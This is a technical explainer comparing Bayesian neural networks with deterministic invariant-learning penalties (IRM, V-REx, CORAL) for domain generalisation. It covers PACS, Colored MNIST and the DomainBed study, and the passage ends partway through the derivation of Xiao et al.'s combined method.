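# Bayesian weight uncertainty and out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks, compared with deterministic invariant learning

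## Shifted domains, distributions over weights, and penalties for invariance

A neural network classifier uses many adjustable parameters, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights so that the network labels a set of examples correctly. Accuracy tends to fall when new inputs come from a different source, such as another camera or hospital, or are of a different kind, such as drawings when the training examples were photographs. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of maintaining accuracy on such inputs.

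Researchers have tried two different remedies for domain shift. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of many weight settings. The argument for averaging is that many settings fit the training examples equally well but disagree about a strange image, so choosing one of them discards useful information. Invariant learning keeps one setting and adds a penalty that pushes the network to treat all its training collections alike. The argument for this penalty is that a network will use any cue that separates the training labels, including backgrounds and textures that change in the next collection, and comparing several collections can expose the cues that stay the same.

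The cases for Bayesian weight averaging and invariant learning are both plausible, but the evidence for each is mixed. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued that averaging over weights should improve both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities. But in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) described a network whose near-exact Bayesian average beat ordinary training by over five points on clean test images but scored only 44% on heavily pixelated ones, where ordinary training scored 69%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, most of them invariance methods, giving each equal tuning effort. No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.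 Yet in *A Bit More Bayesian*, Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported that a network combining weight uncertainty with invariant learning outscored networks that used only one of them.

### Domains and the PACS benchmark

A domain is a collection of data whose inputs are produced in a distinct way. Domain generalisation means training a network on several source domains so that it performs well when tested on another, the target domain. Training uses no data from the target domain, not even unlabelled images.

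Much of the theory assumes covariate shift: the inputs change between training and test while the relation between input and label stays the same. In symbols, with $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label,

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y|x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y) = p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y|x).$$

Only the first factor differs. Drawing a dog in pencil instead of photographing it changes every pixel and leaves the right answer alone.

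That example comes from PACS, the benchmark that most of the argument about combining the two remedies relies on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built it from four styles of image (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. It holds 9,991 images: 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches (*Fuse and Attend*, 2022). In the standard procedure, leave-one-domain-out testing, researchers train a network on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeat this until each style has been the target, and average the four accuracies. When sketches are the target, the network trains on 6,062 photos, paintings and cartoons and no sketches.

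Li and colleagues wanted a harder benchmark than the photo-only ones of the time. To measure difficulty, they compared a network trained within a domain with one trained only on the other domains. The average gap was 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS, an older photo benchmark.

PACS accuracy depends heavily on the base network. Li and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image network, on the pooled source images and averaged 67.05% over the four targets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did much the same with a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and averaged 85.7%. Neither result involves a penalty or a distribution over weights, so a method's gain of two or three points is small compared with the effect of changing the network, and figures from different papers are comparable only when the network matches. These networks also usually start from weights trained on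 ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs, so the photo domain is only loosely "unseen". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary training reached 97.8% on photos, against 79.1% on sketches.

Other image benchmarks come up repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Images | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Photographs, five classes | The source collection: Caltech, LabelMe, Pascal VOC 2007 or SUN09 |
| Office-Home | About 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object | Style: art, clip art, product shots, ordinary photos |
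| Rotated MNIST, rotated Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits; items of clothing | The angle of rotation |
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits | How colour goes with the label |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | The location of the camera |
| DomainNet | Everyday objects and animals | Visual style, from photographs to quick drawings |
| CIFAR-10-C | Small photographs, ten classes | 18 artificial corruptions at five intensities |
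| MNIST to SVHN | Digits | Handwriting in training, house numbers at test |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | Small photographs, nine shared classes | The collection |

Colored MNIST violates the covariate-shift assumption because the domain affects the relation between image and label. Unlike the other rows, the last three have only one source domain, and a penalty for treating source domains differently needs at least two. Much of the Bayesian literature tests on these single-source shifts, which is one reason direct comparisons with invariant learning are scarce.

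### One weight setting, or many

Ordinary training goes by two names. In domain generalisation it is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool all the source examples and choose the weights $w$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i; w),\, y_i),$$

where $f(x_i; w)$ is the network's prediction for example $i$ and the loss $\ell$ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. ERM ignores which domain an example came from.

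Bayesian authors reach nearly the same procedure by another route. They start with a prior $p(w)$, the distribution they assume for the weights before seeing data, and update it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The likelihood $p(D|w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels. The denominator $p(D)$, or evidence, is the average of that likelihood over the prior. The result, $p(w|D)$, is the weight posterior. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates it with a network trained several times on the same data. The random starting points lead to different final weights, and some weights vary much more between runs than others.

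The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the weight setting with the highest posterior density. It maximises $\log p(D|w) + \log p(w)$. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, the second term penalises the squared size of the weights, which is known as weight decay. ERM with weight decay is therefore a MAP estimate, and both literatures use it as their baseline.

Bayesian model averaging uses the whole posterior instead of its peak:

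$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw.$$

The prediction for the new input $x$ is an average of the predictions from all weight settings, weighted by each setting's posterior probability. In practice, researchers draw a number of settings from the posterior and average their predicted probabilities. Drawing these samples is difficult because nobody can compute the evidence for a network with millions of weights, so researchers either run computationally intensive sampling algorithms or replace the posterior with a simpler distribution.

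Variational inference is the replacement strategy. It picks a convenient family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw a setting from $q$, take the logarithm of the ratio of its density under $q$ to its density under the other distribution, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it grows quickly when $q$ puts probability where the other distribution has almost none. A little algebra on Bayes' rule gives

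$$\mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w|D)) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big(-\log p(D|w)\big) + \mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)) + \log p(D).$$

The intractable evidence appears only in the last term, which does not depend on $q$, so training can drop it and minimise the sum of the other two, the variational objective. The first term is the expected loss, which is the ordinary training loss averaged over weight settings from $q$. The second is the KL divergence from the posterior approximation to the prior, which penalises $q$ for departing from the prior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) called these terms the likelihood cost and the complexity cost in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*.

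The usual choice of $q$ is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own independent normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This only doubles the number of parameters, but it cannot represent weights that vary together. To train it, Blundell and colleagues drew each weight as

weight = mean + noise × standard deviation,

with the noise from a standard normal distribution. Because the randomness sits in a separate number, ordinary gradient descent can adjust both the mean and the standard deviation.

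### One neuron, worked through

Suppose a neuron with two inputs and no bias or activation function outputs $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$. After training, $w_1$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and $w_2$ has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. The input is (2, 1).

One draw of the noise, say 1.0 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.0 and an output of 1.2. Another draw, −0.5 and −1.0, gives 0.45 and −0.6 and an output of 0.3. There is no need to keep drawing, since a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian:

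- mean = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8
- variance = 2² × 0.1² + 1² × 0.4² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

If the second input rises to 3, as it might in a new domain, the mean drops to 0.4 and the variance rises to 0.04 + 9 × 0.16 = 1.48. The variance grows because the input has moved along the direction in which the weights are least certain.

Against a standard normal prior, the complexity penalty is 1.93 for $w_1$, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.52 for $w_2$, which has a standard deviation of 0.4. The penalty is almost four times as large for the more precise weight, so training narrows a weight's distribution only where this lowers the expected loss by more than it raises the penalty.

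### Basins and ensembles

A mean-field Gaussian is centred on one solution, which may be its main weakness. The loss surface of a large network has many basins, which are connected regions of weight settings with low training loss. Wilson and Izmailov argued that predictions vary little within a basin but considerably between basins, so a method that samples only one basin averages over nearly identical functions.

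They checked this on a small regression problem where 200 runs of a slow sampling algorithm gave a near-exact answer. Fifty separately trained networks came closer to that answer than mean-field variational inference did. The variational method was badly overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped. This toy problem tests the shape of the uncertainty, so it doesn't show what happens to accuracy on sketches.

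A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every member on all the data, varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and recommended five members as a default. They offered this as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the family is right and reflects uncertainty about which one, while an ensemble combines models into a stronger one. Wilson and Izmailov replied that a deep ensemble is a good approximation to Bayesian averaging because it retrains one architecture to several MAP solutions, which would converge on a single explanation as data accumulated, just as a posterior does. If ensembles count as Bayesian, the Bayesian record on shifted data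 looks much better than it does for distributions around a single solution.

### The general form of an invariance penalty

Invariant learning leaves the weights fixed and changes the objective:

total = average loss on the source domains + λ × penalty.

The penalty is small when the network behaves similarly across source domains. Some methods measure this by comparing internal features, and others by comparing the best final classifier for each domain. The coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the training loss. At λ = 0 the method is ERM. At very large λ, many penalties favour a useless network that gives the same output for every image, because its behaviour is identical across domains.

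An intermediate λ is hard to choose because the images needed to find the best value belong to the target domain and cannot be used. A regularity shared by photos, paintings and cartoons also may not extend to sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described every assumption that a regularity will extend in this way as untestable.

The neuron illustrates how the two remedies can be combined. Let (2, 1) be its input for a photo of a dog and (2, 3) its input for a sketch of one. Deterministic invariance computes the penalty from a single weight setting. With the weights at their means, it compares outputs of 0.8 and 0.4. Probabilistic invariance compares the two output distributions, including their very different variances.

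### Accuracy, calibration and detection

A method can improve three separate things on shifted data, and papers sometimes offer one as evidence for another.

Accuracy on the target domain is the share of labels the network gets right. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pointed out that a network can be accurate and badly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, dividing all of a classifier's raw scores by the same positive constant changes its confidence without changing its top choice for any image.

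The neuron behaves similarly. Suppose a positive output means "dog". About 96% of sampled weight settings give a positive output for the photo, and about 63% do for the sketch. Fixing the weights at their means gives "dog" for both images, and so does averaging over the weights. Weight uncertainty therefore makes the neuron appropriately less confident about the sketch but changes neither label. In a deep network, outputs depend non-linearly on the weights, so averaging can give a different label from a single weight setting. Any gain in accuracy has to come from these changed labels.

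Detecting unfamiliar inputs means giving low confidence to inputs the network should not classify, such as a picture of a teapot shown to a network trained on PACS, which has no teapot class. This can conflict with domain generalisation. A sketch of a giraffe is unfamiliar to a network trained on the other three PACS styles, so a good detector would flag it, but leave-one-domain-out testing gives credit only for labelling it correctly.

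## Deterministic invariance penalties and their record

Invariance penalties differ in what they hold constant across the source domains. Common choices are the features of each class, the overall spread of the features, the best final classifier, and the loss. The network is $f = h \circ g$, where the feature extractor $g$ turns an image into a list of numbers and the classifier $h$, usually the last layer, turns those numbers into label scores. $R_e$ is the average loss on source domain $e$.

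### Matching features

The most direct approach pulls together images of the same class from different domains. Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017), in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, did this with pairs of images. For two images of the same class from different source domains, their alignment loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x_i) - g(x_j)\|^2.$$

For two images of different classes, also from different domains, they added a separation loss,

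$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max\big(0,\; m - \|g(x_i) - g(x_j)\|\big)^2,$$

which is positive only when the features are closer than a margin $m$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss and these two terms over every pair of source domains.

If the feature is the output of the neuron from the previous section, with its weights at their means, its value is 0.8 for the dog photo and 0.4 for the dog sketch. The alignment loss is then ½ × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.08. If the sketch showed a horse but still gave 0.4, and the margin were 1, the separation loss would be ½ × (1 − 0.4)² = 0.18.

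Motiian and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 MNIST digits rotated to six angles. Its accuracy averaged 89.1%, against 87.5% for the better of two earlier methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later got 98.0% from ERM with the full set of digits, so the amount of training data probably matters far more here than the penalty.

CORAL compares whole domains and ignores the labels. Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko introduced its neural-network form in *Deep CORAL* (2016). For two domains whose features have covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, the penalty is

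$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the norm adds up the squared differences between matching entries. Sun and Saenko wrote it for domain adaptation, where unlabelled target images are available during training. DomainBed applies it between source domains and matches the feature means as well. Motiian and colleagues identified a weakness of all such label-free matching: two domains can have identical feature distributions overall while the dogs of one domain lie where the horses of the other do.

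### Matching classifiers and losses

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argued that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong invariance. In their example, $x_1$ is a cause of $y$ and $x_2$ is an effect of it:

$$x_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + N(0, 1).$$

Two training domains differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $y$ depends on which inputs it uses:

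| Inputs | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $x_1$ is the same in both domains. It is also the only safe one, because a new domain could change how $x_2$ is generated, and any weight on $x_2$ could then cause large errors. ERM uses both inputs and relies mostly on $x_2$. A penalty on differences in feature distributions would discourage the use of $x_1$, because its variance doubles between the domains.

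Arjovsky and colleagues therefore asked for features on which one classifier is optimal in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the problem

$$\min_{g,h}\; \sum_e R_e(h \circ g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \in \arg\min_{h'} R_e(h' \circ g) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

Solving this exactly requires an inner optimisation for every domain. They first considered penalising the distance between the shared classifier and each domain's best one. In the regression example that penalty jumps at exactly the solution they wanted, and it shrinks towards zero as the features rely more heavily on $x_2$. Their practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's outputs by a number $s$ and checks whether $s = 1$ is the best choice in each domain:

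$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} R_e(s \cdot f)\Big|_{s=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative is zero when making the network slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that domain.

V-REx uses a simpler quantity. David Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). The penalty is the variance of the losses across the $m$ source domains:

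$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m).$$

As $\beta$ grows, the objective comes to depend only on making the losses equal. A related method, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted combination of the losses, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. Allowing negative weights is the "extrapolation". For example, if the losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and no weight may go below −1, the largest combination has weights −1, −1 and 3 and equals 1.6, more than twice the worst loss in any actual domain. Krueger and colleagues found the variance version simpler, more stable and more effective.

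### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that colour, the misleading cue, predicts the label better than digit shape does in training. The task is to classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly is 75% accurate in every domain. They then coloured images labelled high red and images labelled low green, but reversed the colour for 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training domains and 10% accuracy in the test domain.

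ERM pools the training domains, and in the pooled data colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape with 75%. When the two disagree, the label matches colour about 65% of the time, so the rule with the fewest training errors uses colour alone.

| Method | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
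| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

A short calculation shows how IRMv1 gets this result. Consider a classifier that uses only colour and is always 85% confident, the best confidence for the pooled data. It is overconfident in the domain where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident in the other, so its penalty, the squared derivative, is about 0.0075 in each domain. A classifier that uses only shape and is always 75% confident has the right confidence in both domains, so its penalty is zero. But its loss is 0.56 per domain, against an average of 0.42 for colour. The total favours shape only when the coefficient λ exceeds about 19.

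V-REx can separate the same two classifiers because the colour classifier's losses differ between domains (0.51 and 0.34), while the shape classifier's loss is 0.56 in both. CORAL cannot do this for a pure colour feature, because about half the digits are red in both training domains, so the feature has nearly the same mean and variance in each. Matching features within each class could work in principle, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged, but it would fail if the mix of digits also changed between domains.

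### Too few domains, and features that are not linear

Colored MNIST has a single misleading feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a setting with more than one. It assumes unlimited data from every source domain, so small samples cannot explain any failure it reports. In its model, each label comes with two groups of Gaussian features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while the means and variances of the environmental features vary by domain. The network receives some mixture of both groups.

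If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more source domains than environmental features. Otherwise its solution relies on environmental features. Under mild conditions, there is even a predictor that uses only environmental features, satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant one. Leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS provides three source domains, enough for at most two environmental features, and photos surely differ from cartoons in more than two ways. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a linear guarantee that also requires many domains, but they called it pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

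The result is worse for nonlinear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is nearly optimal under the penalised objective and nearly identical to the invariant predictor on the training distribution. On test domains far enough from the training ones, it agrees with ERM on almost every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, and gradient descent may not find it. The same arguments extend to penalties on the variance of the losses, so V-REx has no better guarantee.

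### Fitting every training example

Large networks usually interpolate, meaning they fit every training example. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that interpolation can rule out invariance. They studied linear classifiers trained on two domains, with more input dimensions than examples. Each input contains a core signal, which relates to the label in the same way everywhere, and a spurious signal, whose strength and sign depend on the domain. They judged classifiers by robust error, the worst error over all allowed values of the spurious signal.

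"Malign Overfitting: Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance" shows that, for some signal strengths and dimensions, a simple two-stage algorithm that does not always interpolate achieves an arbitrarily small robust error, while every learning rule that separates the training data with a positive margin has a robust error of at least 50%. Both results hold with at least 99% probability. An invariant classifier that interpolates exists in this setting, but no algorithm can reliably tell it from the other classifiers that fit the data.

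The conditions are mildest when one domain has far fewer examples than the other, in which case the core and spurious signals can be of similar strength. With balanced domains, the core signal must be sufficiently weaker than the spurious one, and the spurious signal must not reverse much between the training domains. The result is about linear classifiers, but Wald and colleagues doubted that methods that fail in so simple a setting would succeed in harder ones. In their simulations, several popular invariance methods did interpolate.

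Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, found a related weakness in the IRMv1 penalty, which is a squared derivative. They proved that if the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in every domain is at most 2Lδ, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low penalty, whichever features the network uses. The problem is worst when the training domains are alike, because a spurious feature can then produce a low loss in all of them. On Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero in the last 50 epochs, but test accuracy was lower than with the replacements they proposed.

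IRMv1 squares the derivative of a domain's average loss, so positive and negative derivatives from different examples can cancel. Yoshida and Slavakis instead squared the derivative for each example and then averaged, which never gives a smaller value. They then used ideas from risk extrapolation to build two methods. v-IRMv1 adds the variance of the new penalty across domains, and mm-IRMv1 uses the worst extrapolated combination of the domains' penalties.

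In a ten-dimensional version of the cause-and-effect regression, mm-IRMv1 cut the error in the causal weights by between 29% and 72%, depending on how alike the two training domains were. The image results, all with a ResNet-18 network, are more mixed:

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
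| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

ERM had the highest accuracy on PACS. It also beat both of the other IRM variants tested, one of them Bayesian, with and without the new penalties. Calibration differed between the datasets in much the same way. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on Colored MNIST was 57.9 points for ERM and 10.4 for IRMv1. On PACS it was 12.8 for ERM, 12.9 for v-IRMv1 and 14.7 for IRMv1.

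Yoshida and Slavakis distinguished correlation shifts, such as the changing colours of Colored MNIST, from the diversity shifts of PACS and VLCS. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested why ERM should do well on diversity shifts. When people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is usually stable across domains, so a penalty on unstable relations corrects little.

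### The DomainBed study

DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's protocol, was the first large test of these penalties under equal conditions. The preprint compared nine algorithms. The version published in 2021 compared fourteen and has slightly different numbers. It includes IRM, CORAL and V-REx but not the pairwise loss of Motiian and colleagues. The closest method it tests is C-DANN, which trains an adversary network to match each class's features across domains.

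The study covers seven datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. For the five non-MNIST datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. They tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and penalty coefficient, for each algorithm and test domain. They trained on 80% of each source domain and used the other 20% to choose among the settings. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, for a total of 58,000 trained networks.

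They also treated the selection rule as part of the method, and compared three:

- Training-domain validation picks the setting with the best accuracy on the images held back from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source domain in turn, and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains.
- Test-domain validation, or the oracle, picks the setting that does best on images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per setting, at the end of training, and did not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

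Accuracies under the first and last rules were as follows, in per cent. The averages cover all seven datasets.

| Method | PACS, training-domain | Average, training-domain | Colored MNIST, training-domain | Colored MNIST, oracle | Average, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 66.6 | 51.5 | 57.8 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 83.5 | 65.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
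| V-REx | 84.9 | 65.6 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 68.2 |

CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM on PACS and on average, while IRM and V-REx scored lower. C-DANN scored 82.6% on PACS. IRM and V-REx each scored about seven points below ERM on DomainNet, and without that dataset their averages would be roughly level with ERM's.

On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM is 0.5 points when λ is chosen using source images and 9.9 points when it is chosen using target images. These DomainBed figures are averages over all three domains as targets, so they are not comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues. Using colour improves accuracy on held-back source images just as it does on the training images, so ordinary validation tends to select settings that fail on the target domain. The larger gain therefore requires target data.

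Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported that gains over ERM were at most one point under every selection rule, but in their table CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2% under leave-one-domain-out validation. They reported that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level and recommended either ERM or CORAL to practitioners.

Many of the algorithms reduce to ERM when a coefficient is zero, so a fair search can always select a setting close to it, which helps explain the near-ties. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average over all seven datasets by 3.7 points, more than any penalty did. The two MNIST datasets use a smaller network in both cases, so the gain over the other five was about five points. Data augmentation added only about half a point to the overall average. Published gains shrank under the common protocol. For example, RSC, which mutes the features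 a network relies on most, had a published PACS average of 87.8% but reached 85.2% in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited their negative claim to their own setting and allowed that better implementations might yet beat ERM.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

Work since then has mostly raised the ERM baseline. *ERM++* (2023) improved on standard ERM by over 5% across five datasets with no invariance penalty, by making better use of the training data, choosing the final weights more carefully and regularising them. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports reruns of several ResNet-50 methods on Terra Incognita. ERM reached 49.0%, against 46.1% in DomainBed, while IB-ERM, which adds a penalty to compress the features, reached 50.3%, against a published 56.4%. IB-ERM's lead over ERM fell from about ten points to just over one, and on Office-Home it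 was 1.5 points behind.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that domain generalisation methods often fail because most of the theory assumes many diverse domains or some knowledge of the target, and benchmarks provide neither. They also argued that existing penalties mostly enforce conditions that would be sufficient for generalisation while neglecting necessary ones.

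The largest change is in the networks themselves. Many researchers now start from CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions on web-scale data, or from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), researchers fitted a linear classifier to such features with pooled ERM and reported these PACS averages:

| Size of network | CLIP | DINOv2 |
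|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested | 94.98% | 87.63% |
| Middle | 96.70% | 93.76% |
| Largest | 98.59% | 96.08% |

On PACS, DomainBed's ResNet-50 averaged 85.5%, so changing the backbone improves accuracy by as much as 13 points, while DomainBed's best penalty added 0.7. The largest CLIP model leaves little room for improvement there. The study's own method, which gives the classifier information about the domain instead of removing it, helped less as the networks grew.

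Harder datasets still leave room for improvement. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) tests a mid-sized CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets. The model averaged 70.3% with no training on them, 74.3% after ERM and 79.0% with the paper's method, which merges models trained on the source domains. This 4.7-point gain over ERM is much larger than any in DomainBed, and it comes from combining weights. There is little direct evidence on IRM, CORAL and V-REx with these backbones. Yoshida and Slavakis, for instance, used only ResNet-18.

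Older invariance penalties may harm newer models. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), naively applying domain-invariant training to CLIP can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases what the model learned in pretraining. The paper's alternative trains the model to recognise domains better, then separates domain information from classification.

The DomainBed protocol remains in use. The experiments in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) follow its splits and training-domain validation, and add NICO++, a newer six-domain dataset. Instead of following its tuning rule, the researchers set two coefficients using a ResNet-50 on PACS and kept them for every dataset and backbone. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed's result for ERM as motivation for a similar audit of models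 that combine several kinds of input.

*Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP, and adds tests on ImageNet and its variants. Contamination from pretraining data is a more serious problem. A web-scale training set may well include sketches and cartoons of dogs, in which case the sketch domain of PACS is not unseen and a score near 98% partly measures pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* responds by testing on 33 datasets, ranked by their distance from CLIP's training data, and by using a model with some knowledge removed to imitate unseen domains.

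ImageNet weights raise a milder form of the same worry. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which are trained without labels, and evaluating each trained model on several test domains instead of one. It also warns that test data can leak into DomainBed results through the choice of hyperparameter values to search.

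## Combining a weight posterior with an invariance penalty: the method of Xiao et al.

The penalties in DomainBed compare domains using a single setting of the weights. Xiao et al. (ICML 2021) instead compare the probability distributions that result from uncertainty in the weights. Their method adds two such comparisons to the variational objective of a small Bayesian network.

### Two Bayesian layers on top of ResNet-18

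The network is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Only its last two layers, the last layer of the feature extractor (weights $\phi$) and the classifier (weights $\psi$), have distributions over their weights, with a separate Gaussian for each weight. Xiao and colleagues relied on a 2020 finding by Kristiadi and colleagues that making just the last layer Bayesian captures model uncertainty effectively.

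The $\phi$ layer appears to be an addition to ResNet-18, which normally passes its 512 features straight to a classifier. With ten weight samples per layer, the two Bayesian layers add 2.98 million operations per image, which matches a 512-by-512 layer run ten times and a seven-class classifier run 100 times, once for each pair of samples (10 × 512² + 100 × 512 × 7). If $\phi$ is an added layer, it has no ImageNet weights to start from. The extra computation is small compared with ResNet-18's roughly 1.8 billion operations, but each further Bayesian layer multiplies the number of sample combinations. Three layers with 20 samples each exhausted the GPU's memory.

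### The definition of domain invariance

The definition assumes a continuous space of domains and a transformation $T_\zeta$ that carries an image into another domain. The parameter $\zeta$ selects the domain and has a distribution $q(\zeta)$. In Rotated MNIST, for example, $T_\zeta$ rotates the digit by the angle $\zeta$. The rotation matrix in the paper has a sign error in its last entry. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the forms of $T_\zeta$ and $q(\zeta)$ are unknown for photos and paintings.

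Let $x_\zeta = T_\zeta(x_i)$ be the transformed version of image $x_i$. A model with weights $\theta$ is domain-invariant if

$$p_\theta(y_i|x_i) = p_\theta(y_\zeta|x_\zeta) \quad \text{for every } \zeta.$$

Here $y$ is the output of a layer, either the label probabilities or the features, so the same definition covers both Bayesian layers.

The definition only makes sense if no transformation changes the correct label. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, so a network invariant to all rotations could not tell the two apart. The experiments avoid this problem by using only angles between 0° and 90°.

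### Two upper bounds

To measure how far a network is from invariance, Xiao and colleagues first replaced "every domain" with an average over domains. They then took the KL divergence between the output for the original image and the average output for its transformed versions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y_i|x_i)\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[p_\theta(y_\zeta|x_\zeta)]\big).$$

The average sits inside a logarithm, which makes it awkward to estimate from a few domains. Jensen's inequality moves it outside. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and this logarithm enters the KL divergence with a minus sign, so

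$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y_i|x_i)\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[p_\theta(y_\zeta|x_\zeta)]\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y_i|x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(y_\zeta|x_\zeta)\big)\big].$$

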